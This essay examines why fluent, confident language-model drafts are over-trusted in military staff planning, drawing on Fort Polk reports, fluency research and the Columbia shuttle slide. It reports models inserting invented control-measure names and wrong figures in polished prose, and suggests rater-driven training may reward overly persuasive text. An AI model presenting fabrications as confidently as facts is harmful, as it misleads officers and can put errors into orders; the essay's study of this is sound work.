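# Why fluent, confident and well-explained language-model advice is over-trusted in military staff work

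## Staff work, language models and how over-trust is measured

A military staff is the group of officers and specialists who gather information for a commander, work out what the available forces could do, and turn the commander's decision into instructions for other units. Most of this work is reading and writing, and staffs now have language models to help with it. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers, summaries and drafts on request. It writes fluently, usually sounds confident, and gives reasons when asked, whether or not its answer is right.

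A credibility cue is any feature of a text that readers tend to take as a sign of quality, such as polish, tone or a citation. Over-trust is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is. In a headquarters, over-trust can let a false statement pass from a draft into a plan that soldiers carry out. Researchers have measured parts of this problem, but mostly in civilians answering general questions, so we often have to infer how far the results apply to officers.

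### From mission to decision

The US Army's planning procedure, the military decision-making process, has seven steps. The first, receipt of mission, begins when an order arrives from the headquarters above. The staff works out how much time it has and sends subordinate units a warning order, a short early notice that lets them start preparing. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters uses one third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to the units below.

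In mission analysis, the second step, the staff reads the higher order closely. It lists the tasks the order states, the tasks those imply, the limits on what the unit may do, and the deadlines. Each section of the staff also keeps a staff estimate, its assessment of the facts, assumptions and options in its own field. The supply section's estimate might record that the brigade has fuel for two days at the planned rate, and that this assumes one particular road stays open. The sections present their results to the commander in a briefing, usually spoken and supported by slides.

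The staff then develops courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out which unit does what, where and when. It war-games each one against the enemy's likely reactions and compares them using agreed criteria. In the sixth step, the commander receives another briefing and then approves one, changes it or sends the staff back to work. The last step is to produce the operation order, a standard-format document the commander uses to tell subordinate units what to do. It has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal.

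Each of these documents condenses others. If an officer gets a march time wrong in an estimate, the wrong figure goes into a course of action, then into the war game, and appears in the decision briefing as one cell in a comparison table. The commander cannot rework the calculation, so he mostly has to judge the product in front of him and the people who made it. This was true long before language models, and it is why the outward features of a staff product influence him so much.

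### How a false text comes out fluent

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the text so far. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it to make the token that actually came next more probable. They then train it further to favour answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. Generating text this way does not itself require checking the finished sentence against the facts.

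A language model learns form much more easily than particular facts. Many documents show how an operation order is laid out and how officers name phase lines (lines on the map that units use to control their movement). But the name of the phase line that division drew yesterday appears in only one document, which the model may not have. When the name is missing, the likeliest next words still make a well-formed name. Supplying the source document helps, though a model can garble that too.

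Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. This makes errors hard to detect, and users may come to mistake polished writing for reliable content. The paper is a review that draws on other people's experiments, and it does not measure how large this effect is.

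### Where staffs use these tools

GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal to commercial language models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models joined on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude was due to follow until the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

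Adoption was fast. About 80,000 people in the Department of War used generative AI before GenAI.mil launched. Two months after the launch, the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed more than a million unique users. The latest counts are harder to reconcile. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, quoted James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, as saying on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform. A day later the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said up to 2 million people used it each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, and the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, put the figure higher still. The platform cannot have had more users in one week than in total, so Mazol's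 number may have been out of date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, had reported the same 1.7 million on 1 September.

How heavily people use it matters more here, and officials disagree about that too. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Mazol's September estimate was about half a million near-daily users. The lower number is easier to believe, because *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts by May, or about 44 prompts per user over more than five months. All these figures come from officials who are promoting the platform, and none of them separates use for staff estimates from use for travel forms.

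The reported uses include a good deal of staff writing. According to Vincent, the department said the ChatGPT version supports document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can upload their own files and get answers drawn from them. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, is moving more than 50,000 defence policy documents from a search engine onto the platform. Officials have also boasted of using it to draft reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

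In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain says a tool for spot reports, which are short accounts of an event that has just happened, cut a task of about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. That leaves little time to check a draft against its sources. Mazol also said that the department will put the models on its secret and top-secret networks, where staffs do much of their operational planning.

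The fullest account of a staff using such tools for planning comes from three captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Their brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took AI tools to a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. One tool pulled tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order, and the brigade sent out its warning order within an hour. Another produced a structured draft for the mission analysis briefing. The lead planner then talked through the scheme of manoeuvre at the map for twenty minutes while software transcribed him, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the operation order in the correct format. The brigade produced three full orders this way, each in roughly 23 hours, with the officers building the courses of action by hand.

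The captains report that the drafts contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, time-distance calculations off by thirty to sixty minutes, and plausible-sounding names of control measures (the lines and areas on a map used to coordinate units) that appeared nowhere in the original order. They call the problem "hidden confidence". They write that their section chiefs caught these errors because the chiefs refused to treat AI output as validated.

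This is good evidence that the errors occur in real staff products and that trained officers can catch some of them, but weak evidence about how many they catch. The authors were reporting on their own brigade, they give no count of errors, and they could not have listed errors that nobody noticed.

Officers outside the United States are debating the same tools. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, the Italian Army major Vincenzo Gallitelli (2025) examined COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action, and warned against over-reliance on algorithmic outputs and quantitative metrics. His article discusses how AI could affect planning and does not show that Italian staffs use such a system. The Fort Polk captains say that Russia and China have prioritized AI-enabled command and control for several years, but they name no tool that either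 force has fielded.

### Trust and reliance

Over-trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, whereas over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. An experimenter can measure over-reliance by planting wrong answers among the right ones and counting how often people accept them. Ibrahim and colleagues stress the difference between over-trust and over-reliance, and add that the link between them is not linear, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

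In staff work, how much officers trust a model can differ from how much they rely on it. A supply officer with twenty minutes left before a briefing may think poorly of the model but paste in its fuel figures anyway, over-relying on it without over-trusting it. Her colleague may think the model nearly infallible and still check every figure because the unit's procedures require a named validator. A remedy aimed at attitudes, such as a lecture about fabricated facts, would do little for the first officer, who needs more time.

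Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance somewhat more widely, to include handing a task to a system when one should not. A staff that let a model write the commander's intent would be over-relying by that definition, even if the paragraph turned out well. Experiments mostly measure the narrower sense, accepting wrong answers, because those cases are easy to count.

The opposite of over-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Automation researchers call this disuse, and they call over-reliance misuse. A staff that rejects every draft avoids over-reliance but gets no help from the model. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

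Researchers propose automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, as one cause of over-reliance. It can also lead people to overlook what the machine leaves out. If a model's list of implied tasks omits a river crossing, an officer who works from the list may never notice, because the omission gives him no wrong statement to reject. Experiments that count how often people accept wrong answers miss this kind of error.

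### The accuracy formula

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain bridge can carry the brigade's tanks. An officer gets the model's answer and either accepts it or settles on the opposite. He ends up right in two cases: the advice was right and he accepted it, or the advice was wrong and he rejected it. So

accuracy = p·a + (1−p)·(1−b)

where p is the share of right advice, a is the acceptance rate of right advice and b is the acceptance rate of wrong advice. The rate b is the measure of over-reliance. Perfectly appropriate reliance means a = 1 and b = 0, which gives an accuracy of 1 whatever p is. Accepting everything means a = b = 1, and accuracy then equals p. With more than two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice no longer guarantees the right one, and accuracy comes out lower than the formula gives.

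Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the answers are plainly written. Polishing the prose raises both rates by 20 points, to 90% and 60%. The officers now accept more answers but are no better at telling right from wrong, so the effect on accuracy depends entirely on p.

| Share of right advice (p) | Accuracy, plain text | Accuracy, polished text | Change |
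|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | −0.12 |

In the top row, over-reliance rises from 40% to 60%, but the officers' accuracy still improves because most of the extra advice they accept is right. Reporting only b would make this cue look harmful, while reporting only accuracy would make it look like an improvement and hide the fact that the officers could have reached the same 0.80 by accepting all the advice unread.

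In general, a cue such as better writing changes accuracy by p·Δa − (1−p)·Δb, where p is the share of advice that is right, and Δa and Δb are the rises in the rates at which officers accept right and wrong advice. The cue helps when p is greater than Δb/(Δa + Δb). That threshold is one half if both rates rise equally, but officers who already accept 90% of right advice have little room to accept more of it. If better writing raises acceptance of right advice from 90% to 95% and of wrong advice from 50% to 70%, the threshold is 0.8, so the better writing lowers accuracy when the model is right 75% of the time.

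This matters when reading experiments because the experimenter chooses p. If a study makes exactly half of the advice wrong, an equal rise in a and b will leave accuracy unchanged because of that design choice. In a headquarters, nobody sets p, and usually nobody knows it. It probably also differs between tasks within the same document. For example, a model may format a paragraph correctly nearly every time but get march times wrong far more often. The two acceptance rates are therefore more useful than a single accuracy score, since one can combine them with whatever p seems realistic for the task.

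Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Rejecting good advice about the bridge means a detour, but accepting bad advice may mean losing a tank and its crew. If the second mistake is ten times as bad, a cue that raises acceptance of good and bad advice equally does more good than harm only when p exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

A whole operation order is harder to score, because it can be right in most places and wrong in a few. Ibrahim and colleagues list such partly correct output as one reason over-reliance on language models is hard to measure. One way to handle it is to score each checkable statement as a separate question. Suppose a drafted order contains 200 such statements, of which 98% are right and four are wrong. The staff accepts every right statement and catches each wrong one half the time. The formula gives an accuracy of 99%, but two errors get through on average,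 and if the catches are independent of each other, the chance that the order goes out with no errors is one in sixteen.

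## Polished prose as a sign of careful work

Readers may think well-written advice is probably right for two reasons. Easy reading may make a text feel true before they have thought about it, though the experimental evidence for this effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Readers may also reason that an officer who took care over the sentences probably took care over the fuel figures. This used to be a fairly good inference, but language models undermine it because they can write polished prose without anyone having checked the figures.

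### Ease of reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy or difficult it is to take in information. Schwarz (2023) writes that people more readily accept a statement as true when it is easy to process, and that this ease can come from something incidental.

The colour of type can affect whether people judge a statement to be true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". They showed some statements in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants called the harder ones true at about the rate of chance, and the easy ones significantly more often. The effect was small, with a standardised difference of about 0.13 (researchers conventionally call 0.2 small).

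The effect of text contrast on judgments of truth may be smaller still. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies with high-contrast and low-contrast text. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. A sudden switch from hard to easy text, which an earlier experiment had found to matter, made no difference either. After pooling their data with the published experiments, they concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

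Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports that the effect of repetition on judged truth is very robust. A staff reads the same planning assumption in the estimate, the briefing and the order. Repetition may therefore be the kind of fluency that matters most in a headquarters, whether a person or a language model wrote the first draft.

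Concrete wording, like colour, has not reliably been shown to make claims more believable. Hansen and Wänke (2010) found, with 46 participants, that people believed a concrete phrasing ("The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson") more than an abstract phrasing of the same claim ("The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens"), with an effect size of 0.48. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with 246 people in classrooms and 220 online. They found effect sizes of 0.08 and 0.11, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

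The participants in these studies were judging trivia and had little other information to use, yet the surface features of the text affected their judgments only slightly or not at all. There is therefore little reason to assume that smoother wording alone makes an officer believe a false march time.

### Ease of reading and the author's competence

Readers also judge the person who wrote a text. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether needlessly long words make an author look clever. In his first experiment, 71 Stanford undergraduates each read an excerpt from an application to graduate school, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence in the decision. Oppenheimer combined the two answers into a score from −7 to 7. The excerpts averaged 0.67 in their original form, −0.17 when he replaced every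 third noun, verb and adjective with its longest thesaurus entry, and −2.1 when he replaced all of them.

Mechanical substitution might produce bad writing, so he also tried the reverse, replacing the long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the author of the simplified version as more intelligent, at 4.80 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale. In another experiment he used two published translations of a passage by Descartes. Readers who did not know the author rated him 4.7 for the simpler translation and 4.0 for the harder one, while readers who knew it was Descartes gave 6.5 and 5.6. The famous name raised ratings about twice as much as the easier prose did. Similarly, a commander who knows and trusts his supply officer probably relies more on her name than on her writing style.

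The evidence is consistent but not strong. The samples were small and came entirely from Stanford. In the admissions experiment, F(2,70) = 2.46 gives a p-value of about 0.09, although the paper reports it as below 0.05. Oppenheimer also expects experts to find their own field's jargon easier to read than outsiders do, so an officer may easily read a paragraph full of military terms that everyone else would find difficult.

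In Oppenheimer's last experiment, the most relevant to language models, 27 students read an essay printed either normally or on a printer low on toner. The low-toner copies were harder to read for an obvious reason, and their readers rated the author as *more* intelligent (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer argues that people discount a difficulty once they see an irrelevant cause for it, and then overcorrect. An officer who knows that software polished a draft might likewise discount the polish, perhaps so heavily that he underrates sound work. But Oppenheimer adds, citing his own then-unpublished work, that when readers are short of time, as staff officers usually are, the cause has to be much more obvious before they correct for it.

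### What polish used to be worth

The habit of trusting polished work may have a rational basis, because polish was once evidence of care. A logistics captain drafting a paragraph on resupply might have found that she could not finish the sentence about the second convoy without knowing when the road opened, so she would have called someone to ask and then rewritten it. Writing clearly forced her to do some of the checking. Officers who had time to polish their prose had usually also had time to check their figures, while rushed officers mostly handed in work that looked rushed.

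Polished prose was never a fully reliable sign of careful work. Some people write well about things they have not checked, and presentation software had already made polish a weaker sign of care in briefing slides. How strong the link was in real headquarters is unknown. But a commander with no time to redo the calculations could still learn something about the quality of the work from how well it was written.

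*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* uses Bayes' theorem to ask when a reader is justified in taking fluency as a cue to truth. The theorem works just as well for polish. Call a draft sound if it contains no error that would matter to the decision. Then

share of polished drafts that are sound = s·h / (s·h + (1−s)·u)

where s is the share of all drafts that are sound, h is the share of sound drafts that are polished, and u is the share of unsound drafts that are polished.

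Take some invented numbers. Seventy per cent of drafts are sound, and officers working by hand polish 80% of the sound ones but only 20% of the unsound ones. A language model then arrives and polishes nearly everything, 98% of sound drafts and 95% of unsound ones. Out of every 100 drafts:

| | Polish by hand | Polish by model |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and sound | 56 | 68.6 |
| Polished and unsound | 6 | 28.5 |
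| Rough and sound | 14 | 1.4 |
| Rough and unsound | 24 | 1.5 |
| **Share of polished drafts that are sound** | **90%** | **71%** |
| **Share of rough drafts that are sound** | **37%** | **48%** |

The drafts are as good as before, but the ratio h/u, which measures how strongly polish indicates soundness, drops from 4 to about 1.03. At a ratio of exactly 1, polish would be worthless as evidence. A reader who sees a polished draft in the right-hand column should therefore put the chance that it is sound at almost the same seven in ten as before he opened it. If he keeps the old rule, he puts it at nine in ten. The difference is over-trust, and it arises without his making any mistake he could have noticed at the time.

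The effect on his work can be worse than the drop from 90% to 71% suggests. Suppose a chief of staff passes polished drafts after a quick read and sends only the rough ones for checking, which always finds the fault. Without the model, he sends 38 of every 100 drafts for checking and stops 24 of the 30 unsound ones. With the model, he sends about three and stops one or two. More than 28 unsound drafts get past him, up from six, although he follows the same rule just as diligently.

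The example holds the share of sound drafts at 70%, but a model might also raise that share. If about 90% of all drafts were sound, the reader's 90% confidence in polished drafts would be accurate again at the model's polishing rates. Polish would still give him almost no help in finding the unsound 10%. The share of sound drafts could also fall if captains stop doing the checking that writing a draft used to require.

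People can learn to stop treating fluency as a sign of truth. *Reversing the Truth Effect* starts from the idea that people trust fluent statements because, in their experience, such statements have mostly been true. In one of the paper's three experiments, a learning phase reversed that correlation, and participants' judgements reversed as well. In another, participants learned from statements in different colour contrasts that fluent ones were more often false, and they then applied this rule to repeated statements. But a headquarters has no such learning phase. An officer finds out that a polished estimate was wrong only if the error comes to light and someone traces it back to the document, which may take weeks or never happen.

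### Length and style in language-model text

Longer text also used to take more effort to write, and researchers have tested the effect of length using answers written by language models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people in the United States a model's answer to a question and asked how likely it was to be right. In the experiment on length, 179 participants judged 40 answers each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

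For any given question the answer stayed the same while the text around it varied. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The barest had nine words, just the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. (The researchers varied that phrase separately, and it had a strong effect of its own.)

Participants rated the long versions as more likely to be right than the short ones, and the short ones as more likely than the bare ones. The evidence for both differences is strong, with a Bayes factor (how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none) of 25 for long against short and over 100 for short against bare.

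The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Participants scored 0.54 with long versions and 0.57 with bare ones, which the researchers treat as no difference. The probabilities the models computed for their answers, which participants never saw, scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure.

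These ratings measure trust more than reliance. But participants with multiple-choice questions also had to choose an answer, and across the whole study they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, though it was right only about half the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who thought they knew a topic well were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

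The longer versions also gave more reasons, so length alone may not explain the result. Comparing the long and short versions reduces this problem because both include a rationale, but 115 words can still hold much more physics than 34. Steyvers and colleagues think people were reading shallowly and using length as a quick clue, which fits the data, though other explanations do too. They also speculate that the length comes from training, because the human raters whose scores shape a model tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. Training may therefore favour text that convinces more than it should.

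The models in that study are several generations old. Newer ones would get more of the questions right, which would shrink the overestimate, but length would probably still sway readers.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) at the US Army's laboratory showed 320 people, recruited online, GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain income. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, with similar word counts and reading levels across the three.

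Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Participants followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. More persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to taper off in the extreme condition, where participants also took longest to decide. The neutral style is the greater concern for staff work, since few officers write estimates in overtly persuasive language.

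Neither study isolates fluency, so there is little direct evidence on fluent language-model text. Steyvers and colleagues varied length and reasons together. Marusich and colleagues found that the average reading levels of their finished explanations were fairly similar, so their experiment cannot show what effect ease of reading has. Their extreme style also added exaggerated and manipulative language. These features are hard to vary separately in practice. Marusich and colleagues cite Pauli and colleagues (2025), whose prompts for different persuasive styles also produced text of very different lengths.

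Both studies also used civilians, and those in the Army laboratory's study learned after every decision whether they had been right, which staff officers rarely do. In a better test for a headquarters, researchers would plant errors in a supply estimate and write it in two versions, one clumsy and one smooth, with the same facts and about the same length. Each officer would read one version, and the researchers would count the errors they caught. They would also need to record how long each officer spent, because someone who reads the smooth version faster could use the time saved to check the figures.

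## Briefing slides as an earlier case of polish standing in for analysis

Officers were arguing about neat presentation and weak analysis long before language models existed, mostly over briefing slides. Critics said that slides let a staff appear to have thought a problem through when it had only arranged it tidily. Their evidence was commanders' testimony and one famous engineering slide, and the few experiments on presentation format give their criticism little support.

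### How slides replaced papers

Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, notes in his essay on PowerPoint that bureaucracies projected transparencies and photographic slides for many years before presentation software arrived. PowerPoint went on sale in 1987, and by 2010 it took up much of the working day in Iraq and Afghanistan. *We have met the enemy and he is PowerPoint* (2010), a New York Times report that also ran in the Star-Bulletin, reported that General Stanley McChrystal, the American and NATO commander in Afghanistan, sat through two slide briefings a day and three more each week. When a military website asked Lieutenant Sam Nuxoll, a platoon leader in Iraq, how he spent most of his time, he answered, "Making PowerPoint slides." He had to produce an illustrated storyboard whenever he met a local leader or awarded a small grant.

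In *Dumb-dumb bullets* (2009), the retired Marine colonel T. X. Hammes recalled that staffs used to write a two- or three-page paper on each important issue. The leader and the staff members involved read it, often overnight, and then met to discuss it. Most leaders took on no more than three or four such decisions a day, because they had to read and think about each one. Hammes wrote that with slides, a leader decides after a 20-minute presentation and five minutes of discussion. Leaders can therefore make more decisions in a day, and some take over decisions that their subordinates should be making.

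Hammes thought the change also harmed the people preparing the material. Condensing a complex issue to two pages of clear text is demanding work, whereas a staff building 20 to 60 slides spends its time on pictures, fonts and colours. He wrote from experience and offered no measurements, so it is hard to know how good the old papers were.

### What a bullet leaves out

A bullet point often drops the parts of a sentence that give the reasoning. One example in the Star-Bulletin report is "accelerate the introduction of new weapons", which leaves out who should do it, why, and what the staff would give up in exchange. Hammes argued that this vagueness makes agreement too easy. Each reader fills in the missing parts for himself, and people later discover that they agreed to different things.

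Brigadier General H. R. McMaster, who had banned PowerPoint in his command in Iraq in 2005, told the Times that it could create "the illusion of understanding and the illusion of control". He objected to tidy lists more than to messy diagrams. A list of a conflict's causes looks clearer than a diagram but can leave out every connection between them. The diagram of the Afghanistan strategy that became notorious in 2010 looked like a bowl of spaghetti, but it showed that the parts of the war affected one another. Some commanders admired it for that reason, according to Authentic Organizations' *Misleading Image for Army* (2010).

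Colour coding can mislead in a similar way. Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* examines a leaked US military slide on civil conflict in Iraq, on which a green dot meaning "routine" sat beside the words "unorganized spontaneous mass civil conflict". Tufte complained that such weekly ratings make constant violence look normal, and that colours can suggest more certainty than the data allow. He conceded that unleaked slides from the same briefing might have dealt with these problems.

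The most serious military example comes from the planning of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who led the allied ground forces, wanted explicit orders from his superior, General Tommy Franks, on how to conduct the invasion and why. Franks instead passed on the vague slides he had already shown the defence secretary. The Star-Bulletin report takes this account from Thomas Ricks's book *Fiasco* and adds that nobody blames PowerPoint for mistakes in the wars. Franks may simply not have wanted to commit himself and found the slides a convenient way to avoid it. Either way, McKiernan could see that the slides lacked the information he needed.

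### The Columbia slide

On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing 81.9 seconds after liftoff. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at Boeing estimated the damage and presented their results in a set of slides titled *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003). The engineers used Crater, a program that calculates how deeply debris cuts into the heat-resistant tiles under the wing.

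The engineers listed Crater's results for nine combinations of tile type and location, and in six of them the predicted hole was deeper than the tile was thick. At one spot Crater predicted a hole 4.7 inches deep in a tile less than 3 inches thick. The engineers put these figures under a title that included the words "Significant Tile Damage".

On the next slide, the one that became famous, they gave a reason to discount the figures: in earlier tests Crater had predicted more damage than actually occurred. But those tests used much smaller pieces of foam. The slide's main points came in this order:

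| Place on the slide | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | Crater tends to overestimate damage |
| Near the top | "Crater overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly" | The evidence for the title |
| Middle | "Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | Heavy or fast enough foam can break through the coating |
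| Next to last line | "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" | The tests did not cover anything like this impact |
| Last line | "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test" | The foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces |

The slide's last line undermines its title. Crater's overestimate of the damage from a 3-cubic-inch piece is no evidence that it overestimates the damage from one 640 times larger. Later analysis reduced the ratio to 400, but the argument still fails. No sentence on the slide explained this, so readers had to compare the first and last lines to see the problem.

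The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) includes Tufte's analysis of the slide. He counted six levels of hierarchy for 11 simple sentences. The engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times, to mean anything from a barely relevant test result to damage that would kill everyone on board. In "it is possible", "it" referred to damage to the tiles. Tufte proposed a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". The Board agreed that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to life.

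Most of the detail never reached the top managers. The engineers' shortened briefing still took 40 minutes, and the team managing the mission then covered the subject in three. On the tapes, the Board heard the meeting's leader hurrying to conclude that there was no "safety-of-flight" issue. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

### How much the slide explains

Tufte's criticism of the slide is convincing, but the rest of the presentation makes it harder to blame the layout for what managers believed. On the final slide, Parker and colleagues concluded that "safe return" was "indicated even with significant tile damage", subject to an unfinished analysis of the heating with several tiles missing. Managers who came away reassured had therefore understood the engineers' main message, though they may have missed the condition. The layout hid a weakness in an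 argument that the engineers themselves had accepted.

The famous slide was also about the wrong part of the wing. In his notes, Tufte blames damaged tiles for the loss of the shuttle, but the hot gas that destroyed Columbia entered through a hole in one of the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. The engineers discussed these panels two slides later. They had no data from firing foam at the panels, so they used data on ice. They wrote that the panels were "clearly capable" of withstanding impacts at angles of at least 15 degrees, and that foam, being softer than ice, should do less harm. The engineers gave a confident claim and a sensible-sounding reason, with no caveat buried in the small print, and a well-written report could have contained the same mistake.

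NASA's organization also contributed. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers turned down a request for images of the wing in orbit, so the engineers had to prove the danger without pictures that might have shown it. The Boeing team was using Crater for the first time without guidance from the more experienced office that used to run it. Managers were also worried about the launch schedule, and the Board found that the programme's concern about the foam was mostly about the delay it might cause.

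The Board still thought the slides were part of the problem. During its investigation, NASA officials often gave it slides when it expected technical reports. NASA's new safety centre reached a similar view in 2004 after reviewing four other projects, and its director, Ralph Roe, said that engineers needed to go back to writing reports. His remarks appear in a news article that Tufte posted under *New edition of "The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint"* (2003). These judgments deserve some weight because they come from experienced people who read many slides, but nobody can test whether the Columbia managers would have decided differently with a written report.

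### Experiments on presentation format

Researchers have compared slides with other formats in controlled experiments, though not in a headquarters. In *Does a presentation's medium affect its message?*, Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn (2017) simulated business presentations to a corporate board and randomly assigned presenters to use PowerPoint, Prezi (a program that pans and zooms across one large canvas) or no visual aids. The audience watched live over Skype in the first experiment, and a larger online audience watched recordings in the second.

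Audiences rated PowerPoint about as highly as plain speech, and Prezi above both. The researchers found some evidence that the format affected what people concluded about the business, but none that it affected how well they understood or remembered the material. A livelier presentation can therefore get better ratings without any measurable gain in understanding, which is a reason not to judge a briefing by how much its audience liked it.

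Classroom results are mixed too. In *Prezi versus PowerPoint*, students taught with PowerPoint did better than those taught traditionally only on a test two weeks after the main one, and their results did not differ significantly from those of students taught with Prezi. Armed Forces Journal's *PowerPoint* (2012) cites research against the common habit of talking while showing a list of bullet points, and recommends building slides differently rather than giving them up.

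These results count against the idea that slides themselves damage understanding, but they do not test Hammes's main complaints. He compared slides with a paper that people read in advance, whereas Moulton and colleagues compared them with other live presentations. He also thought making slides weakens the author's own reasoning, which an audience's ratings cannot measure. Neither experiment presented the same faulty analysis in two formats and counted how many people caught the fault, so they give no estimate of how much slides add to over-reliance.

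Defenders of PowerPoint say that slides are only as bad as the staff work behind them. A contributor to Small Wars Journal, a military affairs website, responded to a call to ban the program from military education by describing it as "merely a tool" and a symptom of a deeper problem. He thought the real concern was the people using it. The mistake about Columbia's carbon panels supports this defence, since a different format would not have corrected it. But the slide format does make some faults easier to commit. An officer can write "accelerate the introduction of new weapons" on a slide without noticing that he has not decided who will do it. He is more likely to notice if he has to write a full sentence.

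Hammes accepted slides for teaching, background information and urgent operational decisions on matters most participants already understand well. Much of a brigade's planning fits that last description. His criticism applies better to slower, more complicated decisions, such as those made in the Pentagon.

### From missing reasons to supplied ones

Critics faulted slides for leaving out reasoning, whereas a language model readily writes connected reasoning that may be unsound. Suppose an officer asks a model to turn the bullet about new weapons into a decision paper. The model might write that the logistics directorate will speed up deliveries because current stocks will run short by spring, although the bullet mentioned no directorate, shortage or date. A commander reading the bullet would probably have asked who was responsible and why it was urgent, but the paper already appears to contain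 the answers.

McKiernan knew he was missing explicit orders because Franks's slides were plainly not orders. A staff officer with a language model could have turned the same slides into a full set of instructions, including reasons Franks had never given. McKiernan might then have had no sign that anything was missing.

A model could do the same to the Columbia slide and write, "Because Crater overestimated damage in earlier tests, the actual damage should be smaller than predicted." That sentence reads well but repeats the engineers' mistake. A capable model might instead notice the 640-fold difference in size and warn about it, especially if asked to look for weaknesses. The reader could not tell from the smoothness of the paragraph whether the model had repeated the mistake or caught it.

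Full sentences do make a claim easier to challenge than bullets do, because they state it definitely. An engineer who reads "because Crater overestimated damage in earlier tests" can ask how large the test pieces were. When the same claim is scattered across bullets, nobody has quite stated it. Machine-drafted prose may therefore help readers who have the time and knowledge to question it, but harm those who have neither. This is a guess based on how the two formats work, and the experiments on slides do not test it.

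Going back to written papers, the usual remedy for bad slides, is also less effective when a language model can write the papers. Hammes believed that writing full paragraphs makes a briefer think his position through more clearly, but that only works if the briefer writes them himself. His other recommendation, giving the commander and staff a night to read a paper before they discuss it, still makes sense because they have more time to find its mistakes, whether a person or a model wrote it.

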